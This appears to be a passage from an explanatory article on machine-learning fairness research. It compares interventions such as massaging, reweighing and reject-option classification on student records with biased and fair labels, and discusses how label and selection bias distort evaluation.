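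true chance = *p* ÷ (δ + (1 − δ)*p*)

Here δ is the share of qualified people that selection keeps, divided by the share of unqualified people it keeps. In the example δ is one half, so an observed chance of two thirds for women with a degree becomes a true chance of 80%. Because the formula describes a curve, converting the average observed chance gives a different result from converting each chance and then averaging (Jensen's inequality). The women's overall observed rate of one third converts to 50%, but the average of their individual true chances is 44%.

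More data would not remove the gap. The gap explains why two of the methods that Wick and colleagues simulated overcompensated under selection bias, since both aimed for parity on the distorted data.

The theory assumes that the distortion depends only on a person's group and true label. In the student data, the distortion also depended on habits such as study time, so the theory fits that data only roughly.

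### The same students, a different pattern

Defrance and colleagues used the student data in ABCFair to compare seven interventions, most of them at several strengths. They trained a small neural network on the biased labels, scored it on both kinds of label, and averaged the results over five random divisions of the data.

Fairer models were less accurate on the biased labels, as the usual trade-off predicts, but fairness and accuracy rose together on the exam results. The interventions with the better trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the fair ones, which strongly supports Lenders and Calders' complaint about the usual test. But ABCFair shows the opposite pattern to the 2023 benchmark, in which massaging and the reduction method made models fairer but reduced their real accuracy.

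The choice of methods may explain much of this. Defrance and colleagues did not test massaging, and their chart for the student data leaves out the reduction method, although their software includes it. They did run the reduction method on US census records to predict who has public health insurance. At their loosest limit on unfairness between two groups, it reached 72.3% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for a model with no intervention. The other methods that met the limit all scored at least 77.6%. Defrance and colleagues consider these records free of label bias, so the reduction method may lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to prejudiced labels.

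The settings differed too. Lenders ran each intervention at one setting, so her chart cannot show whether accuracy rises or falls as a method becomes stricter. Defrance and colleagues treated parents' education, as well as sex, as a sensitive attribute.

The labelling rule may also matter. Defrance and colleagues describe the biased labels as participants' judgements of whether a student would succeed. That sounds like Lenders' pass-fail rule, but she used the ranking rule in her own experiment. Under the ranking rule, both sexes pass too rarely, so a method that gives them the same pass rate, midway between their labelled rates, leaves girls about 17 points below their real pass rate and boys 14 points below theirs. Under the pass-fail rule, girls pass slightly too often (87.6% instead of 84.3%) and boys too rarely (72.7% instead of 80.8%). The midpoint is then about 80%, which brings boys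 almost to their real rate and leaves girls only about 4 points below theirs.

Going by Lenders' counts, massaging that chose students at random would lower agreement with the fair labels by roughly 28 students under the ranking rule and roughly 11 under the pass-fail rule. The pass-fail rule would make it easier for a method that chooses better than chance to raise agreement, but it would not turn a loss into a gain by itself.

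ABCFair does not settle whether the finding holds. Its accuracy scale for the fair labels runs from 74% to 82%, and a rule that passes everyone would score 82.6%, so some of the gain may come from passing more people. Defrance and colleagues consider the dataset too small for a full evaluation, and they ran most of their tests on census records.

Adriaensen and colleagues used the student data to test a method in which the developer describes the prejudice and the training process corrects for it. A neural network predicts the fair label, a short program converts that prediction into the biased label that the assumed prejudice would produce, and training compares the result with the recorded label. This method did better than the usual interventions on the fair labels, though worse on the biased ones. It has an advantage, however, because its developers can estimate the strength of the prejudice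 from a small sample with both kinds of label. They do not estimate it from biased labels alone, because many combinations of prejudice and classifier would fit those equally well.

### Adding bias on purpose

Magali Legast of the Université catholique de Louvain and colleagues searched a catalogue of more than 200 datasets for a European fairness benchmark. Only Cortez and Silva's original student records met their criteria (Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri et al., 2024, *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*). The records contained almost no discrimination by sex, which made them a poor test of methods for removing it.

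That also made it a possible stand-in for a fair world. In *Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) added controlled bias to real records with little discrimination to get a biased and a fair version of the same data. They extended this short paper into a much larger study, *No evaluation without fair representation* (2025), which they posted in March 2026.

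The larger study uses the 649 student records for Portuguese and records from two Open University courses, one in science (7,040 students) and one in social science (7,632). Men are the disadvantaged group in all of them. To create label bias, the researchers lower the men's scores and then apply the pass mark again:

biased score = *S* − β × *A* × *scale* + *N*

*S* is the real score, *A* is 1 for men and 0 for women, and *scale* is half the distance between the lowest and highest scores. The strength of the bias, β, runs from 0 to 1, and *N* is random noise. If grades ran from 0 to 20, a β of 0.3 would take 3 points off every man's grade. Ignoring noise, a man with a real score of 12 would then fail and a man with 14 would still pass.

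Lenders and Calders create selection bias by deleting records. "Self-selection" is more likely to delete the records of weaker men, as when only the strongest members of a group apply for a job. "Malicious selection" deletes the records of men who passed and women who failed. A third version, which deletes men's records at random, had so little effect that they left it out of the comparison of interventions.

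### Which measurements can be trusted?

Legast and colleagues scored each model on both versions of the test data with five measures. Three were accuracy, demographic parity and equalized odds. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same pass rate among people who deserve to pass, and the same pass rate among those who don't. The other two measures assess whether similar individuals get the same decision and how unequally the decisions benefit individuals.

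Label bias distorted accuracy, equalized odds and the measure of unequal benefit, all of which compare decisions with labels. It left demographic parity and the similarity measure unchanged. Selection bias distorted all five measures, though usually by less than label bias did.

The Open University science course is the clearest case of a misleading test under label bias. Massaging did well on the biased test data but lost a lot of accuracy on the fair data, as did deleting the sex column and a method that flips decisions at random to satisfy equalized odds. Reject-option classification changes only the model's least certain decisions, from fail to pass for men and from pass to fail for women. The versions that aimed for demographic parity and equal opportunity did poorly on the biased data but were the best two methods on the fair data.

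Massaging probably did poorly partly because 82% of the students are men and the method keeps the total number of passes fixed. About half of the students of each sex really passed. If label bias cut the men's pass rate to 20%, the overall rate would fall to about 25%, and massaging would give both sexes that rate. The reject-option method does not fix the total, and because most students are men, it can restore many more passes than it removes.

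Malicious selection produced the situation that Favier and colleagues had predicted. On the science data, reweighing and deleting the sex column made models fairer and more accurate, but on the biased test data the same methods seemed to lose accuracy without improving parity. Massaging and the parity version of the reject-option method improved parity on the biased data by disadvantaging women.

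### The eight interventions compared

The table gives the researchers' overall ratings on the fair data, leaving out the most extreme levels of bias. "Close to fair" means the results were near those of a model trained on the fair data.

| Intervention | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Helps | Close to fair | Close to fair |
| Massaging | Helps | Adds unfairness | Adds unfairness |
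| Deleting the sex column | Helps | Close to fair | Close to fair |
| Equalized-odds adjustment | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |
| Calibrated equalized-odds adjustment | No benefit | Adds unfairness | Adds unfairness |
| Reject option, for demographic parity | Close to fair | Adds unfairness | Adds unfairness |
| Reject option, for equal opportunity | Mixed | Mixed | Adds unfairness |
| Reject option, for average odds | Mixed | Mixed | No benefit |

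Massaging gets a better rating for label bias than it would based on the science course alone. Compared with no intervention, it consistently reduced group differences, while its effect on accuracy ranged from a moderate gain to a slight loss. This result is more favorable than Lenders' verdict of "window dressing", although both studies found that the usual test makes massaging look better than it is.

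The methods that aim for some form of equalized odds use the biased labels to determine who deserves to pass, so they tend to preserve part of the bias. Massaging and the reject-option methods fail under self-selection because the men who remain in the data are unusually strong. The data therefore already favour men, and these methods can only favour them further.

Reweighing's success against selection bias fits the theory in *How to be fair?*, in which reweighing's weights reverse the effect of one kind of selection. In Favier and colleagues' own simulations, however, it had done worse than expected, and they could not say why. Deleting the sex column also worked well here, though it had not helped with Kamiran and Calders' census data. Legast and colleagues attribute its success here to the original labels, which barely depended on sex, and would expect worse results if other columns had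 revealed a student's sex more clearly.

Several interventions improved accuracy and fairness together. The researchers conclude that the fairness-accuracy trade-off disappears when the test data are fair, but their choice of data makes this outcome more likely. They assume that the groups are nearly equal in the fair world, so a method that brings pass rates together usually moves the model's predictions closer to the fair data. To compare the interventions, they replaced the ordinary student data, where girls' pass rate was 5.7 points higher than boys', with a version from which they had removed girls who passed until the rates matched.

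### Why go back to artificial bias?

Calders co-wrote both this study and the 2023 paper, which had criticised simulated prejudice for being too simple. Legast and colleagues give two practical reasons for using simulated prejudice again. Dual-label datasets are very rare, and comparing the effects of different biases requires knowing which one is present and how strong it is. The student dataset contains only one prejudice at one strength, mixed with ordinary mistakes.

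They also start from real records, so the relationship between students' habits and their results is not invented. They accept that these records may already contain some bias, but argue that the experiment still measures how far a known distortion moves a model from its starting point.

But the penalty in their formula has the flaw that Lenders described. It takes the same number of points from every man, so apart from the noise, it never changes the order of the men's scores. This may favour some of the interventions.

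Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) show in *Reranking individuals* that if prejudice shifts a whole group without changing the order of its members, a separate cut-off for each group is enough to correct it. Reordering people within a group is justified only if the prejudice changed their order. The reject-option method in effect sets a separate cut-off for each group, so it is well suited to correcting a uniform penalty. Its strong result against label bias may partly reflect how the researchers created the bias.

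The prejudice in the Antwerp dataset fell hardest on students who studied little. A lower cut-off for boys would probably reach those who studied little last, so recovering the fair labels may require some reordering of the boys.

Many interventions reorder people, though not necessarily in a helpful way. Goethals and colleagues compared rankings before and after each intervention using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of people and −1 when they disagree on every pair. On the original student data, tau ranged from 0.215 to 0.890 for the four methods that act before or during training. On law-school data, tau was −0.758 for the meta-fair classifier, which nearly reversed the ranking. *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* (2024) argues that such reordering contradicts the assumptions that fairness methods usually rely on.

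Legast and colleagues left out methods that act during training because such methods can select weaker members of a disadvantaged group over stronger ones. Their study therefore provides no new evidence on the reduction method or the meta-fair classifier, two of the four interventions in the 2023 benchmark.

Goethals and colleagues also found that interventions change how many people receive a favourable decision. On census data where 23.9% of people had a high income, one method predicted a high income for 0.5% of people and another for 39.3%. Comparing the accuracy of two such models confuses leniency with good judgement, which is also why a rule that passes every student does well on the Antwerp data. Goethals and colleagues recommend measuring how often a model ranks a random deserving person above a random undeserving one, because this doesn't depend on the cut-off for a favourable decision.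 But they computed this measure from the recorded labels, which they said they assumed were correct.

### When only the recorded labels exist

Most developers have no fair labels, and there are legitimate reasons for testing on the recorded ones. If a law simply required equal rates of favourable decisions, a company could reasonably look for the most accurate model that complied. Favier and colleagues accept this logic, but point out that legal scholars doubt that discrimination law can be reduced to such a formula.

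Defrance and colleagues offer a practical approach for when nothing better is available. The developer decides how much unfairness is acceptable and picks the method that performs best within that limit. This is sensible when the labels record facts, such as whether someone has health insurance. But if they record prejudiced decisions, the developer may pick the method that preserves the most prejudice within the limit.

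*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applies one intervention in eight evaluations, including one on the original student records. Testing on more datasets helps show whether a result depends on a particular dataset, but it cannot show whether the labels in any of them are wrong.
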